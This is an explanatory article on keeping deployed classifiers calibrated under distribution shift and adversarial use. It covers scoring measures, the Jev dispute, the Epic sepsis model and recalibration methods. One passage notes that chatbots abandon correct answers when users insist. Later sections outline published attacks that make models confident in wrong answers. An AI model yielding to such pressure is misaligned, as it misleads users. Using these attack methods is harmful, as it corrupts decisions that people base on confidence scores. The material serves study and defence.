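# Keeping deployed AI reliable and calibrated under distribution shift and adversarial users

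## What does it mean for a deployed model to be calibrated, and what can disturb it?

Many machine-learning systems attach a probability to each answer. A spam filter might give a message a 0.9 chance of being spam, and a chatbot might say it is 95% sure when a user asks. People and software act on these numbers, for example by deleting the message or not checking the answer. Calibration is the agreement between these numbers and how often the predicted outcomes occur. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* uses the common example of a weather forecaster. Over a long run of days, it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

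A model can be calibrated at launch and lose its calibration later. One cause is distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to build and test the model and the data it receives in use. Another is adversarial users, who choose inputs to make the model err or misstate its confidence.

### Measuring calibration

Take a yes-or-no question. Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no, and let $\hat{p}$ be the model's score. The model is calibrated when, for every score $p$ that it gives,

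$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p) = p.$$

If a model is calibrated, the answer should be yes in 70% of the yes-or-no cases it scores at 0.7. For questions with many possible answers, researchers often check only the model's top answer, comparing the model's confidence in that answer with how often it is right.

Suppose a spam filter gives each of 100 messages one of three scores, and a person then reads every message.

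| Score | Messages | Spam among them | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the messages, which here gives $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.13$. Real models give many different scores, so an analyst has to group them into bins first, and the result depends somewhat on where the bin edges fall. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, consider this sensitivity a defect of ECE. They argue that a good measure should barely change when a forecast moves from 60% to 59.999%, but ECE can jump.

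The Brier score is the average squared difference between each message's score and its outcome. The five spam messages that scored 0.2 contribute $0.8^2 = 0.64$ each, and the 45 harmless messages with the same score contribute $0.2^2 = 0.04$ each. Adding the rest of the table brings the total to 16.8, and dividing by the 100 messages gives a Brier score of 0.168.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a penalty on forecasts that is smallest in expectation when the forecaster states the true probability. If the true chance of spam is $q$ and the filter's score is $p$, the expected penalty is

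$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the other is zero only at $p = q$, so the expected penalty is smallest there. Some penalties that look sensible, such as the absolute difference, lack this property. If the true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1.0 receives only 0.30, so a model trained on the absolute difference would learn to exaggerate.

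Calibration also differs from ranking. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Here is the filter next to three other ways of scoring the same 100 messages, 33 of which are spam.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter as above | 0.13 | 0.168 | 0.81 |
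| The filter, with its scores moved to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.149 | 0.81 |
| 0.33 for every message | 0 | 0.221 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 for every spam message, 0.45 for every harmless one | 0.45 | 0.203 | 1.00 |

The filter in the bottom row ranks messages perfectly but is very badly calibrated. About half the messages that score 0.55 should be spam, but all of them are. Giving every message a score of 0.33 makes the calibration perfect but the filter useless, because it can't tell messages apart. ECE alone is therefore not enough to choose a model by. The Brier score is worse for the constant 0.33 than for the original, miscalibrated filter, which seems right.

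Moving the scores to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 is recalibration. As MAPIE's *Calibration*, the documentation of a software library, describes it, the operator learns a transformation from scores to probabilities and leaves the underlying model alone. The order of the messages stays the same, so the AUROC does too. (The zero in the table flatters the method a little, because the new scores come from the very messages that test them. On fresh messages some error would remain.)

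Even when a model ranks cases well, decisions often depend on the probabilities themselves. Gopalan and Hu imagine someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. They should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, even a crude one, no other rule that uses only the forecast does better. The best threshold for a miscalibrated forecast could be far from 10%.

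Calibration holds only on average. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but wrong for the few patients with a certain medical history. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within each of a large family of overlapping groups.

### Calibration belongs to a model and its data together

The $P$ in the definition is a probability over a population of cases, so whether the equation holds can depend on the population. Gopalan and Hu therefore define a predictor as calibrated "under the distribution" from which the cases come. Google PAIR's *uncertainty calibration* gives the example of a rain forecaster that loses its calibration when rain becomes rarer, even though its scores stay the same.

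The spam filter illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a second company installs the recalibrated version, with scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Spam and harmless mail each look the same as they did at the first company, but the second company gets four times as much harmless mail for each piece of spam.

| Score | Spam | Harmless | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 180 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 72 | 0.14 |
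| 0.8 | 16 | 16 | 0.50 |

The ECE rises from 0 to about 0.15, although the filter hasn't changed and its AUROC is still 0.81. Half of the messages with a score of 0.8 are now harmless, so a rule that deletes everything at that score will throw away a lot of real mail.

### The dispute over Jev

This became a practical concern in September 2026, when TypeSafe released Jev, a general-purpose classifier. A developer sends it some text and a set of questions with fixed options, and it returns a probability for each option without generating text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) places Jev in a wider class of fast decision models, which map an input to a structured answer in one or a few passes. Rivals soon followed, and *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists products from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI.

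TypeSafe sells Jev as calibrated. The founder's launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), promises "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" with every answer and credits a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The post explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes ranking. The spam filter in the first table would satisfy that description, since a larger share of messages is spam at each higher score, yet its ECE is 0.13. AI Engineer's profile of the company, *Jev CEO* (2026), states the aim correctly: answers with a probability of 80% should be correct about 80% of the time.

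Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, objects that no such promise can hold in general. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive very different mail. Jev gives both the same probability for the same message and prompt, so it may be calibrated for one and not for the other. Jev is convenient because it needs no training data, but Molas argues that this is also why its probabilities cannot fit each customer.

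The argument is conclusive in one case. Suppose two companies receive identical messages but disagree about newsletters, so that 30% of the mail is spam by one company's standard and 10% by the other's. A calibrated model's average score must equal the share of spam. Jev's average score is the same at both companies, so it cannot match both shares, and the two calibration errors add up to at least 0.2 whatever scores Jev returns. The second company in the spam example has a similar problem, because a message that should score 0.8 at one firm should score 0.5 at the other.

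The argument fails if the companies differ only in which messages they receive and any given message is equally likely to be spam at either. A model that gave the true probability for every message would then be calibrated for both, so Molas's title slightly overstates the point. But real models do not give the true probability for every message, and a vendor cannot know in advance whether a customer fits this case.

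A customer could also try to avoid the problem by describing the local situation in the prompt, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Molas points to posts in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 chance of landing heads. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) cites a stress test with 400 rolls of a fair die, where Jev chose face 1 every time with an average probability of 82.9% and was right on 19% of the rolls. The correct probabilities follow from the questions themselves, so the customer's data can't explain these errors.

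On more ordinary work the errors are smaller, and their direction varies. Islam, an engineer at the software firm Verne, had Jev sort banking messages into 77 kinds of request. Its average confidence was 88.1% and its accuracy 79.5%, with an ECE of 0.086. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, used Jev to code Texas police reports of road crashes and compared it with 2,416 human judgments. They found that its probabilities rank cases well but overstate how common things are. According to the figures Islam quotes from their audit, the probabilities were not extreme enough, so the low scores for rare events were still too high. TypeSafe could not correct both sets of results with a single adjustment, because the banking scores need to move toward the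 middle of the scale and the crash scores toward the ends.

Other tests gave similar results. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats seven political science studies, found that Jev was better calibrated than the token probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna when each question was asked once, but not consistently better than those of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. *Jev in the Wild* (2026) reports that accuracy and calibration varied by task in earlier evaluations.

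TypeSafe has not published figures that would settle whether Jev is calibrated. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence, notes that Jev's architecture, training data and reward are not public, and that the company tests Jev against the average answer of two frontier models. Agreement with bigger models has some value, but it does not establish calibration, because if those models are overconfident, a perfect copy of them will be too.

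In practice the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. According to AI Engineer, developers can test Jev on their own data to set the thresholds at which a person reviews a case. Molas recommends treating the outputs as good scores and recalibrating them on a few hundred labelled examples. Recalibration seems to work, and it can require even fewer labels. Islam cut the typical error on held-out messages from 0.092 to 0.059 with one correction fitted on 50 labels, and using 400 labels helped almost no further. Rafe and Das cut theirs by a factor of 3.3. However, the correction holds only while the customer's data stay the same.

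### Three ways the data can change

One customer over a year can differ as much as two customers on the same day. To sort the possible changes, write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the true label. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y).$$

Each type of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

**Covariate shift** changes $P(X)$, the frequency of the inputs, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Suppose a model predicts from the weather whether a commuter train will be late. Winter brings more snow, but a snowy day is as likely to cause a delay as before. A model that gives the true probability for every kind of weather would stay calibrated. A coarser model might predict 0.3 for both snowy and windy days, when the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. That prediction is calibrated while snowy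 and windy days are equally common, but once snowy days are three times as common as windy ones, the train is late on 40% of the days for which the model predicts 0.3.

**Label shift** changes $P(Y)$, the frequency of the labels, while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. During a flu epidemic, more of a doctor's patients have flu, but flu causes the same fever and cough as before. A patient with these symptoms is now more likely to have flu, so the score should be higher. The second company's spam problem was label shift. At a score of 0.8, the odds had been four to one in favour of spam, but they fell to even when harmless mail became four times as common.

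**Concept shift** is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label given the input. Suppose a shop cuts its return period from 60 days to 30. The right answer to a customer asking to return shoes bought 45 days ago changes from a refund to a refusal. The messages customers send may stay the same, so an operator who watches only the inputs would see nothing unusual.

Actual changes often combine several kinds of shift. A flu epidemic also sends worried people with ordinary colds to the doctor, which changes what the patients without flu look like.

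### Four ways users interfere

None of those changes is aimed at the model. Users' behaviour often is, and it takes four main forms.

A user can alter a single input, as when a spammer misspells a few words until the filter lets the message through. Calibration gives little protection against this because it describes averages. Of the messages that a calibrated filter gives a 90% chance of being harmless, 10% are harmful. A spammer who finds one of those can send a million copies, and the filter will be 90% confident and wrong about every copy.

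Users can also adapt strategically, spending effort or money to change their own features or behaviour and get a better decision from a model they know. Someone who knows that a lender's model favours low card balances might pay off a card the week before applying and run the balance up again afterwards. Such changes need not be malicious, and sometimes they are real improvements, since a borrower who permanently reduces their debt may well be safer to lend to.

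If a system keeps learning after launch, users can feed it bad data. For example, spammers can open accounts and mark their own messages as "not spam" to try to change the filter. If they succeed, the filter becomes less accurate for everyone.

Finally, a user who insists for a few rounds that a chatbot's correct answer is wrong can get the chatbot to abandon the answer, or to keep it but state a different confidence. The facts and the underlying model stay the same, but the input changes because it includes the conversation.

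### Whether the truth comes back

An operator's options for handling these problems depend heavily on what it later learns about outcomes. A weather service learns the next day whether it rained. A lender waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. The company behind a chatbot usually does not find out whether an answer was right unless it pays someone to check.

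An operator who gets true labels quickly can compare the model's scores with outcomes and correct the scores without knowing what kind of change took place. If labels never arrive, every correction depends on an assumption about which part of $P(X, Y)$ has stayed the same, and unlabelled inputs alone cannot confirm that assumption. Even Islam's modest repair needed 50 labelled messages. The first question about any method for keeping a model calibrated is therefore whether it needs true labels after deployment, and how soon.

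## Which kinds of shift and manipulation break calibration, and by how much?

How much an operator needs newly labeled data depends on what has changed. If one label has become more common, the model's probabilities can be far off, but the operator can correct them with a single number. Even a small shift can be impossible to correct without newly labeled data if the right answers to the same inputs have changed.

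### Label shift

A flu epidemic, the earlier example of label shift, leaves a model's scores too low. To see by how much, suppose a clinic built its model when 10% of its feverish patients had flu, and the share has since risen to 35%. Write $\pi$ for the share of flu cases in training and $\pi'$ for the share in use. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with features $X$ has flu are

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid X)}{P(Y=0 \mid X)} = \frac{P(X \mid Y=1)}{P(X \mid Y=0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

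Under label shift the first fraction on the right stays the same and only the last one changes. To correct a score, the clinic multiplies its odds by

$$k = \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.35/0.65}{0.10/0.90} \approx 4.85.$$

A score of 0.50 means odds of 1. The corrected odds are 4.85, so the patient's true probability of having flu is $4.85/5.85 \approx 0.83$. Scores near the ends move less. For example, 0.90 becomes 0.98. The largest gap between the score and the true probability is $(\sqrt{k}-1)/(\sqrt{k}+1)$, which here is about 0.38 and occurs at a score of 0.31.

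The correction works even for a crude model, provided the model was calibrated before the shift. The score depends only on the input, so flu patients still get the same spread of scores as before, and so do patients without flu. The clinic needs to learn only the current share of patients with flu, but if it gets that share wrong, the corrected scores will be wrong too. If it believes the share is 20%, it will correct 0.50 to only 0.69.

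### Covariate shift

Covariate shift does its harm when one score covers different kinds of case, as with the train model that gave snowy and windy days the same 0.3. The harm has a limit, which a second example makes visible. Suppose an app that identifies plants gives a confidence of 0.7 to equal numbers of sharp and blurry photos, and is right about 90% of the sharp ones and 50% of the blurry ones. In the poor light of winter, blurry photos come to make up 90% of this group, and accuracy at a confidence of 0.7 falls to

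$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.54.$$

The gap of 0.16 is the change in the share of blurry photos (0.4) times the difference in accuracy between sharp and blurry photos (0.4). Accuracy could not fall below 0.5 even if every photo were blurry. One remedy is multicalibration, which would make the app score sharp and blurry photos differently. Another is importance weighting, which gives old labelled cases more weight if they resemble the new inputs.

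Neither remedy helps much with inputs unlike anything in the training data. If users start photographing plants underwater, the app has no record of how often it is right about such photos, so a score of 0.7 could correspond to almost any accuracy.

The size of a change in the inputs is thus a poor guide to the damage. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied models that use labelled examples to make predictions about tabular data without retraining. Across 14 datasets, some shifts reduced accuracy and others were harmless, but methods that only compare old and new inputs can flag both. They also tested a version of one model, TabPFN, that its developers had prepared for drift using synthetic data from changing processes. Every harmful shift remained harmful, and this version did measurably worse than the original on three datasets.

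### Concept shift

Under concept shift, neither the base rate nor the mix of cases behind a score limits the calibration error. In the earlier example, a shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30. If its model is still 95% confident that a customer with 45-day-old shoes should get a refund, it is now wrong every time, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.95.

Unlabelled inputs cannot fix this because you can't tell from the messages which policy applies. Jev could not suit two companies with identical mail and different standards for spam for the same reason. Importance weighting, for example, compares how common each kind of message is before and after the shift. If customers send the same mix of messages as before, the ratio is 1 for every message and the method changes nothing.

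In practice a new policy may also change the messages, perhaps because more customers complain. The shop could then notice that something has happened, but it would still have to find out the right answers.

### The same system under two kinds of shift

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in a controlled experiment with classifiers that sort users' requests by intent. Some requests in the dataset, CLINC, are out of scope, which means they match none of the available intents. A gate answers a request only if a reliability score clears a threshold. They used a labelled sample to choose a threshold that ensures, with high probability, a precision of at least 0.90 (at least 90% of the answers given are right). If no threshold passes this test, the gate answers nothing.

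Out-of-scope requests make up 6.25% of the dataset's usual evaluation pool. When the researchers raised them to 30% of the traffic, a form of label shift, precision under the old threshold fell to 0.753. A drop of this size is consistent with the odds correction. Going from 6.25% to 30% multiplies the odds of an out-of-scope request by 6.4. If a gate starts with a precision of 0.95 and all its errors are out-of-scope requests, this lowers its precision to about 0.75.

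For concept shift, the researchers left the inputs unchanged and turned a fraction of the confident correct answers into errors. The repairs had very different results.

| Shift | Repair | Precision | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the true label shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated ratios | 0.867 | 0.687 |
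| 5% of confident correct answers become wrong | New labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| 10% of confident correct answers become wrong | New labels | No answers | 0 |

Reweighting with the true shares brought precision back above the target, but the gate then declined more than half the requests. This is hard to avoid, because correcting a probability makes it accurate but doesn't make the request any easier, and fewer answers are 90% likely to be right when out-of-scope requests are common. Reweighting with estimated ratios, which came from a second classifier trained to tell old traffic from new, let the gate answer more requests but left precision below 0.90.

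The concept shifts did more harm, even though they look much smaller. Reweighting could not correct for them, so the gate needed new labels, and even then a 5% shift roughly halved the share of requests it answered. Raising the threshold did not remove the errors because they occurred among the confident answers, which the gate relies on. At a 10% shift, even a group of answers that had been perfect would have a 10% error rate, the maximum allowed.

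Showing that an error rate is below 10% takes far more data when the true rate is 9% than when it is 5%. For a gate with fifty separately tested groups, Priye and colleagues calculate that each group needs 450 answered examples for an 80% chance of passing at a true error rate of 5%, and 13,407 at 9%. Detecting a shift can also be slow. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic caught a 2.5% concept shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

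A real policy change might be easier to handle than the change in this experiment. It usually affects a recognisable group of requests, such as returns after 30 days, and a model retrained on new labels could learn to identify them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Outside the laboratory, several kinds of shift often occur together. A well-studied example is a model from Epic Systems, a medical records software company. The model scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

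In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They found poor discrimination (ranking) and poor calibration, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model ranked patients correctly by risk 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

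Part of the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little clinical use. This is in effect concept shift, because the same patient can have one label in the vendor's data and another on the ward.

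Epic's sepsis model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to a follow-up study described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across outside tests. A later review from Northwell Health put the average at 0.65, according to TechTarget.

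Differences in how common sepsis is cannot alone explain that range, because label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, as it did for the spam filter at the second company. Something else must have varied, such as the patients, the definition of sepsis or the way each study scored the model. A hospital that applied only the odds correction would have fixed at most part of the problem.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had tuned it. For each system, they found the score at which an alert would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

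| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at best 14% of its alerts were correct. But a threshold from one hospital is still unsafe at another. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. This does not prove that the scores are miscalibrated, since even a perfectly calibrated model could need different thresholds for different patient populations.

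The model had its highest AUROC at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct there than at Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common. A hospital that judged the model by AUROC alone would miss this difference.

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally. Many hospitals may not have acted on the earlier findings, since more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, while 95 were using the new one.

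### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can do more damage than any of these accidents without changing a single answer. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) introduced an attack that leaves an image classifier confident in its wrong answers and unsure of its correct ones. For each image, the attacker calculates which tiny pixel changes would raise the model's confidence in its current answer, then applies them if the answer is wrong or applies the opposite changes if it is right. If this changes the answer, the attacker halves the pixel changes and tries again.

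On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the attack left the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard classifier, at 76.01% but raised its Brier score from 0.336 to 0.656. (This version of the score adds up the squared errors over all possible labels, so it can be as high as 2.) The attackers achieved this without access to the model's internals by calculating the changes on ten similar models. With full access to another classifier, EfficientNetB0, they made it wrong on almost all of the 20% of images it was most confident about.

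More elaborate ways of estimating confidence gave little protection. Averaging five networks slightly improved the Brier score under attack, but the averaged networks' score still worsened from 0.317 to 0.633. For a network trained to decline doubtful images, the error rate on the images it accepted rose from 0.67% to 8.29%.

An attacker has to know the right answers to do this much harm, but Galil and El-Yaniv point out that a second accurate model could supply them. Some attackers would not need the right answers. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval.

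The attack is also cheap. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, used only the probabilities that a model returns. With an average of about 73 queries per image, they raised the ECE of a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, from 0.052 to 0.606. The theoretical ceiling is higher still. Let $q$ be the model's accuracy and $K$ the number of categories. The worst an attacker can do is to push every wrong answer to a confidence of 1 and every right one down to $1/K$, the lowest confidence that a top answer can have. The ECE is then

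$$q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-q) \times 1 = 1 - \frac{q}{K},$$

or about 0.99 for this classifier. An attack that only raises confidence does much less harm to an accurate model, because most of its high scores are deserved. On CIFAR-100 such an attack brought the ECE to just 0.124. On another dataset, Caltech-101, it slightly improved calibration, since the model had been underconfident to begin with.

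These attacks are harder to detect than ordinary ones, probably because they don't have to push an image across the boundary between two answers. On CIFAR-100, one detector had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 against ordinary attacks, but 0.71 against attacks that lowered confidence and 0.52, close to guessing, against attacks that raised it.

Obadinma and colleagues also tested a wide range of defences and found significant limitations in all of them. Their own defence was the strongest overall. It raises low confidence scores on the assumption that the model is usually right. That may restore the average score, but it makes low scores less useful for spotting doubtful answers.

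### Why a guarantee for the label does not protect the probability

Some classifiers come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the answer. A common method is to classify many noisy copies of the input and combine the results. The certificate protects accuracy under attack, but it does not necessarily protect calibration.

Certifying that an attacker can't change a model's answers doesn't guarantee that its confidence stays calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 80 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on these questions. Even if every answer is certified, an attacker can still lower the confidence of the right answers to 0.55 and raise that of the wrong ones to 0.99. The answers stay the same, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to $0.8 \times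 0.45 + 0.2 \times 0.99 \approx 0.56$.

Limiting how far each confidence can move still allows large calibration errors. Suppose a second certificate keeps every confidence between 0.7 and 0.9. The attacker moves the right answers to 0.7 and the wrong ones to 0.9, which gives an ECE of $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.42$. Anyone who accepts only answers above 0.85 now gets only wrong ones. The Brier score rises less, from 0.16 to 0.23, so part of the jump in ECE reflects its sensitivity to small movements in confidence. But the attack still harms anyone whose threshold lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

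Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far calibration can fall while the answers stay fixed. On ImageNet, changes of at most 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale raised a ResNet50's ECE from 3.70% to 47.23%. The ECE of a model that had gone through adversarial training (learning from attacked images) rose only from 9.03% to 13.54%. This model was much better calibrated than the ordinary one under attack, but worse calibrated on normal images.

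Emde and colleagues also tried to bound the damage across a whole set of cases. The Brier score is worst when the model's confidence is at the bottom of its permitted range for every right answer and at the top for every wrong one. ECE is harder to bound because the attacker also influences which bin each case falls into, so they used a numerical search for the worst combination. On CIFAR-10, a simpler set of small images, the search found a worst-case ECE of about 11% for small changes to the image and 56% for changes twenty times as large. Training against attacks on calibration lowered the 56% to 47%. The search can miss the true worst case, so these figures are estimates rather than proven bounds.

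The latest attempt, *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026), bounds the calibration gap in each confidence bin separately. The bound is the sum of the gap on normal images, an allowance for sampling error, and the most that an attack of a given size should move the confidence. On eight medical imaging tasks, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins. But it was loose, often 0.3 to 0.5 away from the measured gap, which cannot exceed 1.

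The argument for the bound also has weaknesses. Fillioux and colleagues estimate how fast confidence can change from its slope at the original image, but the slope may be steeper nearby. They also use a formula for sampling error to cover any accuracy lost to the attack, but an attacker chooses the changes deliberately, so their effect need not resemble random sampling error. The method also assumes that the data have not shifted. On three further tasks where the training and test images differ, the bound for one network, ResNet-18, held in only 23% to 57% of bins. A hospital whose patients have changed could therefore lose its protection against attackers too.

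### Ranking the changes

The table lists the changes from most to least damaging. This order is a judgement, because the figures come from different tasks and depend heavily on the size of each change.

| Change | Damage to calibration | What a repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on confidence | ECE from 0.04 to 0.47 and from 0.05 to 0.61 in tests | No dependable repair; adversarial training reduces the damage |
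| Concept shift | A gap as large as the score itself | New labels |
| Label shift | A gap of up to 0.38 when the base rate goes from 10% to 35% | The new share of each label |
| Covariate shift | 0.16 in the plant example, more for unfamiliar inputs | Reweighting, if the old data cover the new inputs |

The order is nearly reversed when these problems are ranked by how easy they are to fix. Label shift is the easiest, followed by covariate shift and then concept shift. Attacks are the hardest because the attacker can respond to the fix. For example, if an operator learns that a score of 0.55 now means "almost certainly right" and adjusts for it, the attacker can push scores in the other direction.

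For most operators, concept shift is probably a bigger worry than attacks on confidence, because it is more likely to happen. A shop changing its return policy is enough to cause it. An attack requires someone with a motive and fine control over the input, and the most damaging attacks also require knowing the right answers.

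## Can training and recalibration before launch make confidence survive a shift?

Before launch, an operator usually has plenty of labelled data from the past and none from the setting where the model will be used. Several methods use the old data to make a model's confidence more reliable, and some keep it reliable under changes the operator anticipated. None helps with concept shift, when the right answers change, because the old labels don't show what the new answers are. A few dozen labels from the new setting can sometimes correct the errors in confidence that remain.

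### Temperature scaling

Most classifiers compute a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer and then convert the raw scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides them all by one number, $T$, before the conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The operator picks the $T$ that gives the best average logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, on labelled cases kept out of training. A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident, and a $T$ below 1 makes it more confident. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the answers, so accuracy stays the same.

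Suppose a classifier of satellite images has to choose between forest and farmland, and the two raw scores differ by 3. The model's confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-3}) \approx 0.95$. If only 88% of such answers are right on clear images, a $T$ of 1.5 corrects the confidence to $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. Suppose accuracy at the same raw scores then drops to 60% on cloudy images. The right $T$ would be about 7.4, but the model still uses 1.5 and is still 88% confident. A $T$ of 7.4 would have been just as wrong on clear images, and the operator cannot tell from those images that the model will need a different value.

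Temperature scaling is also the wrong shape for label shift. For the flu clinic, the odds correction multiplied every patient's odds by 4.85, which adds 1.58 to the logarithm of the odds and raises every score. A temperature moves scores above 0.5 in one direction and scores below 0.5 in the other. Platt scaling, a close relative for yes-or-no questions, adds the missing term:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

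Here $a$ acts as a temperature and $b$ can correct for a change in the base rate, but the operator still needs data from the new setting to choose $b$.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift. Temperature scaling worked on familiar data but frequently failed under even moderate shift, according to a summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026). *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that, in the same work, calibration got worse even where accuracy partly held up.

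### Ensembles and Gaussian-process layers

Ideally, a model would become less confident by itself when an input is unfamiliar. Deep ensembles are a simple attempt at this. The developer trains several copies of a model from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. The copies agree on familiar inputs because they learned from the same labels, but training doesn't force them to agree on unfamiliar ones. If three of five copies give "forest" a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it 0.1, the average is only 0.58. The method fails when all the copies make the same mistake.

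A Gaussian-process layer replaces the last layer of the network with a whole distribution over functions that fit the training data. For each input it computes an average raw score $\mu$ and a variance $s^2$, which is larger where the training data leave the answer open. For a yes-or-no question, averaging over the functions gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\mu\big/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}\right)}.$$

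The square root acts as a temperature that varies by input. With $\mu = 3$, confidence is 0.95 when $s^2$ is 0 and 0.73 when $s^2$ is 20. However, the layer can only measure unfamiliarity in the features it receives from the rest of the network. If the network turns a cloudy field into almost the same features as a clear one, $s^2$ stays small and confidence stays high.

Lehmann and colleagues tested all three methods on satellite and aerial images in August 2026. They used 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features): eight trained on satellite or aerial images, seven trained on ordinary photographs, and a simple baseline with no learned features. They froze each encoder and trained a final layer on top of it for each of four classification datasets. They chose the temperature using 400 clean images per dataset, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur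 to the test images at five levels of severity.

Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. Confidence fell much more slowly, so almost every model became overconfident. Temperature scaling made no useful difference.

| Encoder learned from | ECE, clean images | ECE, third level of cloud | Same, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
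| Satellite and aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Ensembles of five final layers reduced the error only slightly at the third level. For one encoder, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at that level but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. This was a hard test for ensembles because all five layers received the same features from the same frozen encoder. Copies of the entire network might disagree more often on cloudy images.

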